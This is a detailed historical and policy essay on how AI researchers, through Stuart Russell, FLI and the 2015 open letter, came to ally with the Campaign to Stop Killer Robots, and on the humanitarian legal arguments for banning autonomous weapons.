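# The 2015 AI researchers' letter and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

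## The disarmament coalition and the AI safety community before they met

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 a coalition of human rights and disarmament organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed governments to ban such weapons by treaty. In July 2015 thousands of researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics signed an open letter calling for a similar ban. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter. At the start of 2015 the Campaign (now called Stop Killer Robots) and the AI researchers had hardly any shared history. They have now been allies for more than a decade, though they came from different professions, feared different things and did not always agree on which weapons a treaty should cover.

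### Autonomous weapons and drones

In the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, defined killer robots as computer-directed weapons that, after launch, find and attack targets with no more human involvement. He said they were not self-willed "Terminators". For example, a soldier might launch a small aircraft with an explosive charge, set it to circle over a valley for two hours, and leave it to dive on anything its software classifies as a tank. The soldier does not know which vehicle it will strike, when it will strike, or who will be standing nearby, and nobody approves the strike before it happens. A remotely piloted drone may look much the same in the air, but its pilot watches the video, picks the target and decides when to fire.

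The founders deliberately left armed drones out of their demand. Many of them objected to drones too, and worried that a campaign for "a human in the loop" would make piloted drones look respectable by comparison. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, replied that a ban on autonomous weapons would not stop anyone from arguing against drones on other grounds (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

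The definition is clear for the aircraft over the valley but much less clear elsewhere. Some ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles with very little human input, and campaigners who discussed these systems in 2013 found them acceptable. They also saw that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee human judgment, since an operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is hardly making a decision. They put off deciding exactly where to draw the line, partly on the advice of Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch (HRW), who pointed out that treaty negotiators usually settle definitions last. Meanwhile, they used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for what they wanted to ban.

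### The humanitarian disarmament method

Most of the people who started the Campaign had helped ban other weapons before. Their approach, humanitarian disarmament, starts from the harm that a weapon does to people, whereas traditional arms control starts from the security of states and the balance between them. "We don't do arms control," Mary Wareham of HRW, the Campaign's first coordinator, told the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who quote her in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019).

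The model for the disarmament coalition was the campaign against landmines. Six non-governmental organisations (NGOs) formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in New York in October 1992. They published photographs, yearly counts of people killed or maimed by mines, and figures on lost farmland and the strain that treating amputees put on hospitals. Their only demand was a total ban. Armies had treated mines as ordinary equipment, and the campaigners wanted governments to see them as a humanitarian disaster that no decent state would be associated with. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had been reporting on mines for decades, at first preferred technical fixes such as self-destruct mechanisms, and endorsed a ban only in February 1994.

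Campaigners hope this kind of stigma will restrain even governments that don't join a treaty. The largest military powers tend to stay out of humanitarian treaties, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the later one on cluster munitions. A treaty still strengthens the stigma, as Docherty told her fellow campaigners in 2013. It can also ban a weapon's development and production as well as its use, while the laws of war mostly don't cover development and production.

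NGOs cannot sign treaties, so they need governments to sponsor one, and they usually find sponsors among small and middle-sized states. Canada sponsored the treaty on landmines, and Norway sponsored the one on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Negotiations usually start in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members meet in Geneva and by custom decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support.

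The consensus rule has an advantage, since an agreement that nobody blocked includes the major military powers. In 1995 CCW members banned blinding laser weapons before armies widely used them, and the Campaign's founders constantly cited that protocol as proof that a pre-emptive ban was possible. They also knew how fragile consensus was. In November 2013 the convention's 117 members agreed to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons the following year, with four days of expert discussion. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots admitted in *Our first year of campaigning* that this looked unambitious on paper, but a single objection could have prevented it, and the organisers described a "collective sigh of relief" when the chair's gavel came down.

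Thirteen years later, in November 2026, the same rule worked against them. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the members, by then 128, from opening treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although the Campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The members agreed only to work for two more years on a text and left its legal status undecided. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final document.

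When CCW talks deadlock, campaigners can pursue a treaty outside the convention. CCW members spent 1995 and 1996 on landmines and produced tighter rules instead of a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to separate talks in Ottawa, where a state that opposed a ban could stay away but could not veto it. The Mine Ban Treaty followed in 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and governments adopted a convention in 2008. The Campaign had considered this option from the beginning. At the end of 2013, its organisers wrote that whether a ban on autonomous weapons came as a new CCW protocol or as a separate treaty "really is not the question".

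### From four academics to a campaign

The first organised attempt to restrain robot weapons came from academics. Sharkey had been warning journalists about them since 2007. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Asaro, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They wrote papers and called for international action, with little effect. "It has felt like shouting down a wind tunnel most of the time," Sharkey said in 2013. The large organisations were not interested at first. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that both HRW and the ICRC had turned the subject down as too close to science fiction.

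This changed within about a year. An internal planning memo at HRW mentioned autonomous weapons in October 2011. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British NGO that two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign had set up, publicly called for a ban. HRW then invited about a dozen activists to New York, where on 19 October 2012 representatives of seven NGOs agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The seven were HRW, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a scientists' organisation that had long worked against nuclear weapons. (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put the meeting in November and list some different organisations, but the Campaign's own 2013 statements agree on October.) A month later HRW published *Losing Humanity*, the first detailed NGO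 report on the subject, which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war.

Autonomous weapons were an awkward fit for the methods of experienced disarmament campaigners. There were no victims to count or photograph, no government had offered to sponsor a treaty, and the technology was hard to explain in a sentence. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think the campaigners chose the issue because of their careers. The cluster munitions work was winding down, a small circle of professionals had skills and contacts to reuse, and organisations wanted to enter a new field early enough to decide how everyone else would describe the problem. On this account, HRW moved when it did because Article 36 had moved first. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also argue that the demand for a ban suited the disarmament professionals. ICRAC had at first favoured regulation, which would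 have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, a subject the academics knew better than the lawyers and lobbyists.

The dates and interviews support much of this account, and the campaigns clearly shared personnel. Wareham had worked on both earlier campaigns. Steve Goose, who ran HRW's arms division, had been central to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. He was married to Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign and now represented the Nobel Women's Initiative. But rivalry between organisations cannot be the whole explanation, because Williams had called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons" in an April 2011 article, before either HRW or Article 36 had done anything public. She told fellow campaigners that she had come across the subject while writing about drones and had been horrified.

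On 22 April 2013, some sixty activists met at Amnesty International's offices in London to plan the Campaign's work. Goose told them they would need a wide coalition of NGOs, a core group of "champion governments", and the support of the ICRC and UN agencies. He expected the Campaign to succeed through moral revulsion at the idea of a machine deciding who lives and who dies, which he compared with the reaction to blinding lasers. The next day the organisers launched the Campaign publicly in Parliament Square, where a friendly-looking robot handed out bumper stickers.

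They wanted governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws, before any army had them. Wareham coordinated the work from HRW, and a steering committee made the main decisions. The committee had grown from seven members to nine by then, with the addition of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan. By the end of the year the coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries.

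These plans hardly relied on people who worked on AI for support, apart from ICRAC's own members and a statement by scientists that Sharkey was organising. Participants at one workshop in London listed groups that might resist a ban, including arms manufacturers, wealthy high-tech states, and roboticists who believed that AI would one day protect civilians better than soldiers do. They also noted that scientists were split on the question and that many depended on funding from people with an interest in the answer.

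### The AI safety community in early 2015

The organisation that would bring AI researchers into the debate did not yet exist. FLI held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014. Its founders were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, the Harvard doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Autonomous weapons were not the reason for founding it. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) described a body that would support research and initiatives "for safeguarding life". (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which Tallinn had also co-founded, and an existential risk is one that threatens the survival or the long-term future of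 humanity.)

FLI joined what is now called the AI safety community, a small network of researchers, institutes and donors concerned that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale. Besides CSER, it included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Members of the network worried mainly that systems far more capable than any that existed might pursue goals their designers had not intended. In 2014 many AI researchers regarded this as speculation, and the network had few ties to the people building the technology.

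FLI set out to create those ties. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a private conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. FLI and Tallinn paid for the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not repeat what others had said without permission. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, the presidents of two leading associations of AI researchers, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It also includes biographies of Google's general counsel and Elon Musk.

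An open letter came out of the meeting within days. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 4,000 a week later. They included researchers with no particular connection to the safety institutes, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks lay behind much of the field's recent progress. The text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories recommended more research into making AI "robust and beneficial", summed up their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and did not ask governments to prohibit anything.

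The Campaign worked very differently. Its members were organisations that routinely dealt with governments, and many had experience of war zones or treaty conferences. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had once assisted New Zealand's disarmament ambassador. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that when the Campaign appeared, officials and even serving officers asked what had taken it so long. This welcome did not amount to support for a treaty. Britain openly opposed a ban in 2013, and in 2019 Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen still saw no government ready to do for autonomous weapons what Canada had done for landmines.

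FLI's contacts were in universities and technology companies. A few of the people in Puerto Rico had worked in the US government, including a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, but most of the group was unfamiliar with arms control. Russell was a partial exception because he was developing a seismic monitoring system for the United Nations to help verify a nuclear treaty.

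The two groups also differed clearly in funding. By Wareham's account, the Campaign had begun with no funds, staff or website, and its review of its first year ended with an appeal for donations. FLI still relied on volunteers in early January 2015, but on 15 January Musk gave it $10 million to distribute. The gift was mainly for research grants, most of them to AI researchers, and did not make FLI a rich lobbying organisation, but it showed that the institute could attract a donor as wealthy as Musk eight months after its launch.

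The two groups already had one link through Heather Roff, a scholar of international ethics at the University of Denver and a member of ICRAC, whom FLI had invited to speak about autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico. *Artificial intelligence research call*, a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots post from the same month, welcomed the open letter and highlighted a passage from the attached twelve-page research agenda. In that passage, Russell, Tegmark and their co-authors listed how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons among the problems that deserved study. The phrase came from Article 36, which used it for the standard that a person must exercise real control over each use of force. The Campaign was already demanding such control when the AI researchers took up its definition as a research question.

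## How AI researchers came to join the call for a ban, 2013–2015

Charli Carpenter recorded the early dismissal of robot weapons as science fiction. This dismissal is easy to understand, because HRW works mainly by documenting abuses and in 2009 had none by autonomous weapons to document. Carpenter later interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), which examines how much science fiction influenced the politics of the issue.

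### Human Rights Watch writes to Stuart Russell

HRW had changed its mind by the autumn of 2012. In February 2013, two months before the Campaign's public launch, it emailed its Northern California committee to ask for support. The Berkeley computer scientist Russell was a member of that committee. He therefore became involved through a human rights organisation, almost two years before FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

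Russell (2022) recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the email puzzled him. HRW had spent decades investigating atrocities committed by humans, yet it was now warning that robots would lack human compassion. It also said a robot might mistake children with toy guns for combatants.

Russell has given two versions of his answer. In the 2022 essay, he says he suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. He told the AI company Zeta Alpha (2023) that he had rejected HRW's arguments but had replied that everyone should work for a ban anyway, because such weapons would end up as weapons of mass destruction. The two replies are quite different, because a code of conduct binds the people who write software and a treaty binds governments.

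Both accounts could be true if he wrote more than once. But the code of conduct seems more likely to have been his first reply, because the essay dates his thinking about cheap weapons of mass destruction to early 2015, when he was preparing a talk for the UN. Neither account is reliable on exact dates. The essay says HRW's report on killer robots grew out of a 2013 UN report, but HRW had published it in November 2012. In both accounts, HRW's email brought him into the debate but did not by itself win him over.

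In the Zeta Alpha interview, he was still urging researchers to press their professional societies for a policy on autonomous weapons. He pointed to the chemical societies, which back the treaty against chemical weapons and don't let their members work on such weapons.

### The scientists' statement of October 2013

Other computer scientists had meanwhile joined the call for a ban through ICRAC, which released a statement on 16 October 2013 with 272 signatures from engineers, AI experts, roboticists and members of related professions in 37 countries. *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013) listed some of the better-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who would sign FLI's letter on robust AI fifteen months later, and James Hendler, a former chief scientist of the information systems office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The announcement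 gave Sharkey and Wareham at HRW as press contacts.

The signatories called for a ban on developing and deploying weapons that autonomously decide to use violent force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013) includes the full text of their statement, and most of its arguments resemble HRW's. They worried that robots would blur human responsibility for killing. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge whether force was proportionate, then or in the foreseeable future. They also drew on their own field, arguing that nobody could predict how weapons running complex algorithms would behave when they met one another, and that such encounters might start or escalate a conflict.

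In a comment published with the statement, Hinton added that AI could improve people's lives in many ways and that researchers should promote those uses by supporting a ban. The 2015 letter made much the same appeal to the field's own interests.

Five days after the statement's release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited it at the UN in New York while urging governments to begin international talks, according to the Campaign's *It's Time for International Talks*. CCW members agreed to hold such talks the following month. France had already been gathering support for the idea, so it is unlikely that the statement contributed much to the decision. The statement does show that prominent AI researchers had publicly endorsed a ban seven months before FLI held its launch event.

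ICRAC's statement did not bring in the field as a whole. ICRAC kept it open for more signatures, but in January 2015 HRW was still giving the total as "more than 270". FLI's letter on robust AI gathered over 4,000 signatures that month. The comparison is a little unfair, because FLI asked people to support useful research and ICRAC asked them to oppose a class of weapons. Still, FLI could clearly reach many AI researchers whom the Campaign had not.

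### Three meetings in January 2015

The two groups met repeatedly in January 2015. Heather Roff of ICRAC spoke at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico at the start of the month. On 22 January Kenneth Roth, the executive director of HRW, sat on a panel with Russell at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2015) notes that Roth argued for a ban there. A week later Steve Goose, the head of HRW's arms division, went to Austin, Texas, for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

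AAAI had invited Goose to debate Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who had argued for "ethical autonomy" in unmanned weapons. Goose's talk, which HRW published as *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was the Campaign's most direct appeal to AI researchers before the 2015 letter. In London two years earlier, the campaigners had made few plans that depended on AI researchers, but Goose now told his audience that the Campaign needed their expertise to win a ban and to make it effective.

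He adjusted the case to his audience. He said the Campaign wanted to stop only research on technology that was useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. It did not oppose AI research, military robots or greater autonomy in weapons. He mentioned the technical objections but did not go through them, partly for lack of time and partly because he recognised that many in the room expected to overcome them. He also warned of a robotic arms race, in which one country's acquisition of these weapons would push others to follow. This was one of several concerns for HRW, but it became the main argument of the 2015 letter.

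Goose wanted individual researchers to sign ICRAC's statement. He acknowledged that it went further than the Puerto Rico letter, but argued that it was consistent with that letter's call for "beneficial" AI. He also wanted AAAI to issue a statement, and reminded members that their charter called for the responsible use of AI. AAAI apparently did not do so, since in 2023 Russell was still hoping that it and other professional societies would soon begin serious discussions of a policy. The researchers who responded did so as individuals, six months after Goose spoke.

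### Russell in Geneva

Russell first spoke to diplomats about autonomous weapons on 13 April 2015, when CCW members opened their second meeting of experts on the subject. Ninety countries sent representatives. Russell came as one of thirty outside speakers on the official programme, not as part of the Campaign's fifty-member delegation. He shared the opening technical panel with Andrea Omicini of the University of Bologna and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write American policy on autonomous weapons. Roff spoke on another panel the next morning.

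Russell describes his task as clarifying what "autonomy" meant, judging whether the weapons were feasible, and weighing the arguments for and against them. He compared an autonomous weapon with a chess program. A programmer writes the code and somebody presses the start button, but neither chooses the moves, which depend on positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon selects its targets based on what its camera picks up after launch, which its operator cannot know in advance.

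He was much more alarmed than the campaigners about how soon such weapons could be built. He recalls that HRW and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said it would take 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. He thought all the components already existed. Self-driving cars could track people and vehicles in video, robots could map the inside of a building, and small drones could fly in formation through narrow windows.

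Mark Gubrud, who read ICRAC's opening statement that day, described the talk in The New Atlantis (2015). According to Gubrud, Russell badly frightened the diplomats, especially when he explained that a gram of explosive, shaped to focus the blast, could pierce a human skull. Russell also complained that governments were discussing only the next few years of technology when they should be asking where an arms race would end. Gubrud was a sympathetic witness. He had been working on the danger of an arms race himself, and in the ICRAC statement he warned of rapid proliferation and global instability.

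In the same session, ICRAC's delegates asked Russell where the AI community stood on autonomous weapons. According to Wareham, he said that AI and robotics researchers were ready to help and were in the process of taking a position on a ban, because silence would put their reputation at risk. He assured governments that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI. The campaigners therefore knew in April that some public position was coming, though Wareham does not mention a letter.

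The talk changed few minds among the governments that mattered most. Russell found himself very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. Cuba and Pakistan had already supported a ban. Gubrud was more hopeful about China, whose delegation, if he heard correctly, noted warnings by Russell and Stephen Hawking that superintelligent AI might escape human control. That would mean a concern of the AI safety community had entered the treaty talks before the community had taken any joint position on weapons.

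### From a comment in *Nature* to an open letter

Russell put his case to fellow scientists in May in *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence* (2015), a *Nature* feature in which four researchers discussed the risks of intelligent machines. He warned that armies could deploy weapons in the millions and leave people "utterly defenceless", according to a summary in eeNews Europe. He also wrote that letting machines choose whom to kill might violate human dignity, that police forces might turn the same technology on civilians, and that nobody had clearly defined "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". HRW and Article 36 had raised similar concerns for years. His comment was thus closer to the campaigners' case than his later recollections suggest, since those dwell on his disagreements with them.

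FLI publicised the comment within days, when Tegmark's *AI Ethics in Nature* (2015) recommended it to readers of the institute's website on 6 June. By then FLI was also choosing how to spend the money Elon Musk had given it in January. It awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams over the year, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

One of these grants went to Roff, for a joint project with Article 36 on meaningful human control. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* (2015) sets out the plan but does not state the amount. The researchers would build a dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, record which functions were already automatic, and examine how people kept control of them. They would also bring computer scientists, roboticists and ethicists together with lawyers and diplomats, and contribute the results to the talks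 between governments.

So money that Musk had donated to keep AI beneficial was supporting research with a founding member of the Campaign. Most of FLI's grants had nothing to do with weapons, and the institute was not funding the Campaign. But in January FLI had listed the definition of meaningful human control as an open research question, and it gave part of the work of answering that question to people who were already using the concept to argue for a treaty.

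Russell said that after Geneva, supporters of a treaty in the AI community realised they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations". He told Zeta Alpha that his *Nature* comment "became this open letter". An NPR radio report from the time, carried by GBH (2015), supports his recollection by crediting him with the idea for the letter.

Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with over 11,000 other people, including Hawking and Musk. The number of researchers eventually reached 4,667. Walsh said the organisers wanted to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

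FLI had a smaller role than the common label "the FLI letter" suggests. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote only that the institute had "helped organize" the letter. FLI hosted the text, checked the signatures and managed the list, while Walsh handled the press.

### Whether the Campaign helped to write the letter

The organisers' accounts describe no role for the Campaign in the drafting. Tegmark's announcement does not mention the Campaign, and Russell credits the AI community, with help from non-profits such as FLI. The Campaign did not claim authorship either. The record does not show whether any campaigner saw or commented on a draft.

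Some of the wording clearly came from the existing debate. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", almost exactly as Goose had defined them in Austin. It asks for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", Article 36's phrase, and cites the ban on blinding lasers, the Campaign's favourite precedent. This does not prove that a campaigner was involved, because Russell could have picked up all three at the April meeting, where eighteen states expressed interest in meaningful human control on the first day alone. The word "offensive" is evidence against a campaigner's involvement, because the Campaign did not use it to limit its own demand.

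Two people with ties to the Campaign did sign. A copy of the list in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) includes Goose. Roff also signed, and within seven months she had spoken at FLI's conference, addressed the CCW, won an FLI grant with Article 36 and endorsed the researchers' letter. The researchers most likely wrote the letter themselves, with much of its vocabulary coming from two years of contact with campaigners. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* went further and described the letter as an echo of the Campaign's arguments since 2013. That description fits the demand for a ban better than the reasons for it, since the researchers said little about the laws of war and a great deal about an arms race.

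### The Campaign's welcome

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter on the day of its release. Its post *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) described the signatories as "swelling the ranks" of a fast-growing global movement and included a photograph of the participants in FLI's Puerto Rico conference.

Most of the post closely retells the researchers' letter. It repeats their warnings that autonomous weapons could be a third revolution in warfare, that an arms race would be almost inevitable if a major power decided to develop them, and that cheap weapons would reach terrorists and dictators. It also repeats their fear of a public backlash against AI, which had little to do with the Campaign's aims. The organisers seem to have been content to let the researchers make their own case. They added no paragraph on the protection of civilians, human dignity or accountability,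 although HRW had published a report on accountability that spring.

The post adds italics to the sentence in which the researchers called autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades", far sooner than the 20 to 30 years that Russell remembers HRW using. It leaves out the letter's comparison of these weapons with Kalashnikovs and its warning about the selective killing of an ethnic group. Its opening sentence describes a call to ban autonomous weapons in general, and the qualifier "offensive" appears only much later, in a quotation.

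The Campaign presented the signatories mainly as experts. It first mentioned more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, then named Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and counted 21 of his laboratory's staff. It mentioned the celebrities afterwards, in a sentence about what the media had noticed. It then named ten women, among them Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who had also signed ICRAC's statement in 2013. The Campaign had been following the representation of women closely. In her report on the April meeting, Wareham pointed out that all 18 expert speakers in 2014 had been men, and that Russell's panel was the only all-male one in 2015.

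The post contained surprisingly little about what governments should do next. It described the next milestone as 13 November, when CCW members would decide by consensus whether to continue and deepen their talks, but made no direct demand of them. The Campaign did have detailed demands. In June, Wareham had proposed that states create a formal Group of Governmental Experts, the body in which CCW members had prepared earlier agreements, and then agree at the end of 2016 to negotiate a new protocol. The researchers' letter mentioned none of these steps, and the Campaign did not use the occasion to explain them.

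### Peter Asaro's reply

Peter Asaro, the philosopher who had co-founded ICRAC, linked the researchers' letter to the talks more explicitly in an early August essay in *Scientific American*, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). Writing as a member of "our coalition", by then 54 NGOs from 25 countries, he welcomed the researchers' support and said that campaigners still had to persuade the states in the CCW to move towards negotiating a treaty.

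Asaro combined the humanitarian case with the researchers' case. He began with the laws of war and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He went on to the threats to global stability that the letter had raised, and ended with the moral question of whether machines should decide who lives and who dies. For him these dangers "taken together" made a ban necessary. He also warned that enemies could hack the weapons and that conflicts could escalate without any human decision, two threats to stability that the researchers had not mentioned. ICRAC had raised the danger of escalation in its 2013 statement. The academics inside the Campaign had therefore been combining the two sets of arguments for some time before the letter appeared.

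He compared the letter with the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955, arguing that both mattered because their signatories knew the technology best. The comparison also connected the researchers to the Campaign's history. The Pugwash Conferences, which had a seat on the Campaign's steering committee, had been founded in direct response to the Einstein–Russell manifesto.

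## The humanitarian case for a ban

Asaro's essay began with the laws of war, as had the Campaign's case. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's summary (2012), the report argued that weapons that chose their own targets would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. It also argued that holding anyone accountable for the harm these weapons did would be so hard that the law would lose some of its power to deter.

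HRW and the clinic developed these claims in a series of later reports. *Making the Case* (Docherty et al., 2016), published by Human Rights Watch, is their fullest reply to critics and answers sixteen objections to a ban. Some of their arguments rest on what machines cannot do and would weaken as machines improve, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. HRW tends to present both kinds together, but critics who expect the technology to improve have an answer only to the first kind.

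### Distinction and proportionality

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and forbids them to target civilians, a rule called distinction. A good camera might be enough to apply this rule if every fighter wore a uniform, but in many wars fighters dress like everyone else, and a soldier has to judge people's intentions from their tone of voice, expression or posture. Attackers also may not target fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, and from a distance these fighters may look much like ones who are still dangerous.

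HRW argued that people can read such signs because they identify with other people, and that programmers could not prepare a machine for every situation. It expected sensors and processing to improve but thought it "not credible to assume a solution will be found". HRW supported this forecast with experts' doubts rather than tests of any system. Russell and other AI researchers considered the forecast a poor foundation for a treaty.

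An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply this second rule, proportionality, a machine would have to identify everyone and everything near the target, so any weakness in distinguishing civilians from combatants would also affect this judgment. It would have to estimate the military advantage, which changes with the course of the battle, and weigh lives against it, though the two have no common unit. The usual legal test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack, and HRW doubted that anyone could write down in advance what is reasonable.

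Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war and one of HRW's main critics, conceded part of this. He was sure that programmers could get a machine to estimate the likely harm to civilians, but he thought a machine was unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, though it was possible in theory. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, accepted that proportionality is partly an ethical question about how much weight to give civilian harm and military advantage.

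Schmitt and his co-author Jeffrey Thurnher also answered that the commander can make the judgment before launch, so the machine need not make it at all. HRW replied that the legality of an attack depends on conditions when the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander sends an aircraft to circle over a valley that contains tanks and no civilians, and an hour later a line of refugees comes down the road beside the tanks. The commander's judgment, though sound at launch, is now badly wrong, and nobody can reassess it.

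This is probably HRW's best legal argument, because it depends less on how well software recognises objects than on how long the weapon operates and how much can change in the meantime. But it supports limits on a weapon's operating time and area at least as well as it supports a total ban.

Some critics proposed allowing autonomous weapons only where civilians are scarce, such as in deserts or under the sea. HRW had heard a similar argument from defenders of cluster munitions, who used to describe a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then fired the munitions into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is more about armies than about machines, and it would count against almost any weapon that is lawful only in special conditions. But good evidence supports it as a prediction of how armies behave once they own a weapon.

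### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who debated Goose in Austin, believed robots might eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than people, because a robot does not shoot out of fear, anger or exhaustion. He proposed building in an "ethical governor", software that would check a planned attack against those laws and block the attack if it broke them. He acknowledged that "daunting problems" remained.

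HRW agreed that the point about emotions had some merit, but replied that emotions also protect people. It cited Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger who had concluded from research on killing in war that most people strongly resist taking a life, and that some will die rather than do it. HRW acknowledged that the studies mostly concerned enemy soldiers, and assumed that people must be even more reluctant to kill civilians. That assumption is reasonable but doesn't establish that soldiers are safer than machines. HRW's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concedes that people also violate human rights, "sometimes egregiously".

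The argument about compassion is stronger when it concerns orders from above. Even hardened troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, so a dictator has to worry about being disobeyed. Machines would remove that worry, and more capable machines would increase the danger because they would carry out a massacre more efficiently. Arkin's governor might block the order, but as HRW pointed out, a repressive government could override any restraints the designers had programmed.

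HRW also questioned whether getting these benefits required removing the human. Semi-autonomous weapons can be just as precise and keep soldiers out of danger while a person still approves each shot. Full autonomy would mainly add speed, scale and the ability to keep fighting after the enemy has cut communications. HRW saw these as dangers, because fast machines could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening, and nobody could call off a weapon that was out of contact. This is a good reply to people who support autonomy on humanitarian grounds, but it is less likely to persuade an army that expects its opponent to jam its radio links.

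HRW's position is hardest to defend if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Distinction and proportionality would then favour the machine, and a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. HRW mostly treated this possibility as too remote and speculative to guide policy. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, addressed it directly, saying that if these weapons were morally unacceptable, nothing could justify deploying them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". HRW quoted him to back its position, which suggests that it would support a ban even if more civilians died as a result.

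### The accountability gap

Suppose the aircraft over the valley mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the family riding on it. *Mind the Gap* (April 2015), a report by HRW and the clinic, is about who would be held responsible for such deaths.

A court could not try the weapon, because a crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and software has no intentions. Punishing it would also be pointless, as Robert Sparrow, later a co-founder of ICRAC, had argued in 2007. A commander who launched the weapon to kill civilians would be guilty, which HRW never denied. But a commander who launched it to destroy tanks, with no reason to expect that it would attack civilians by mistake, would not have given a criminal order.

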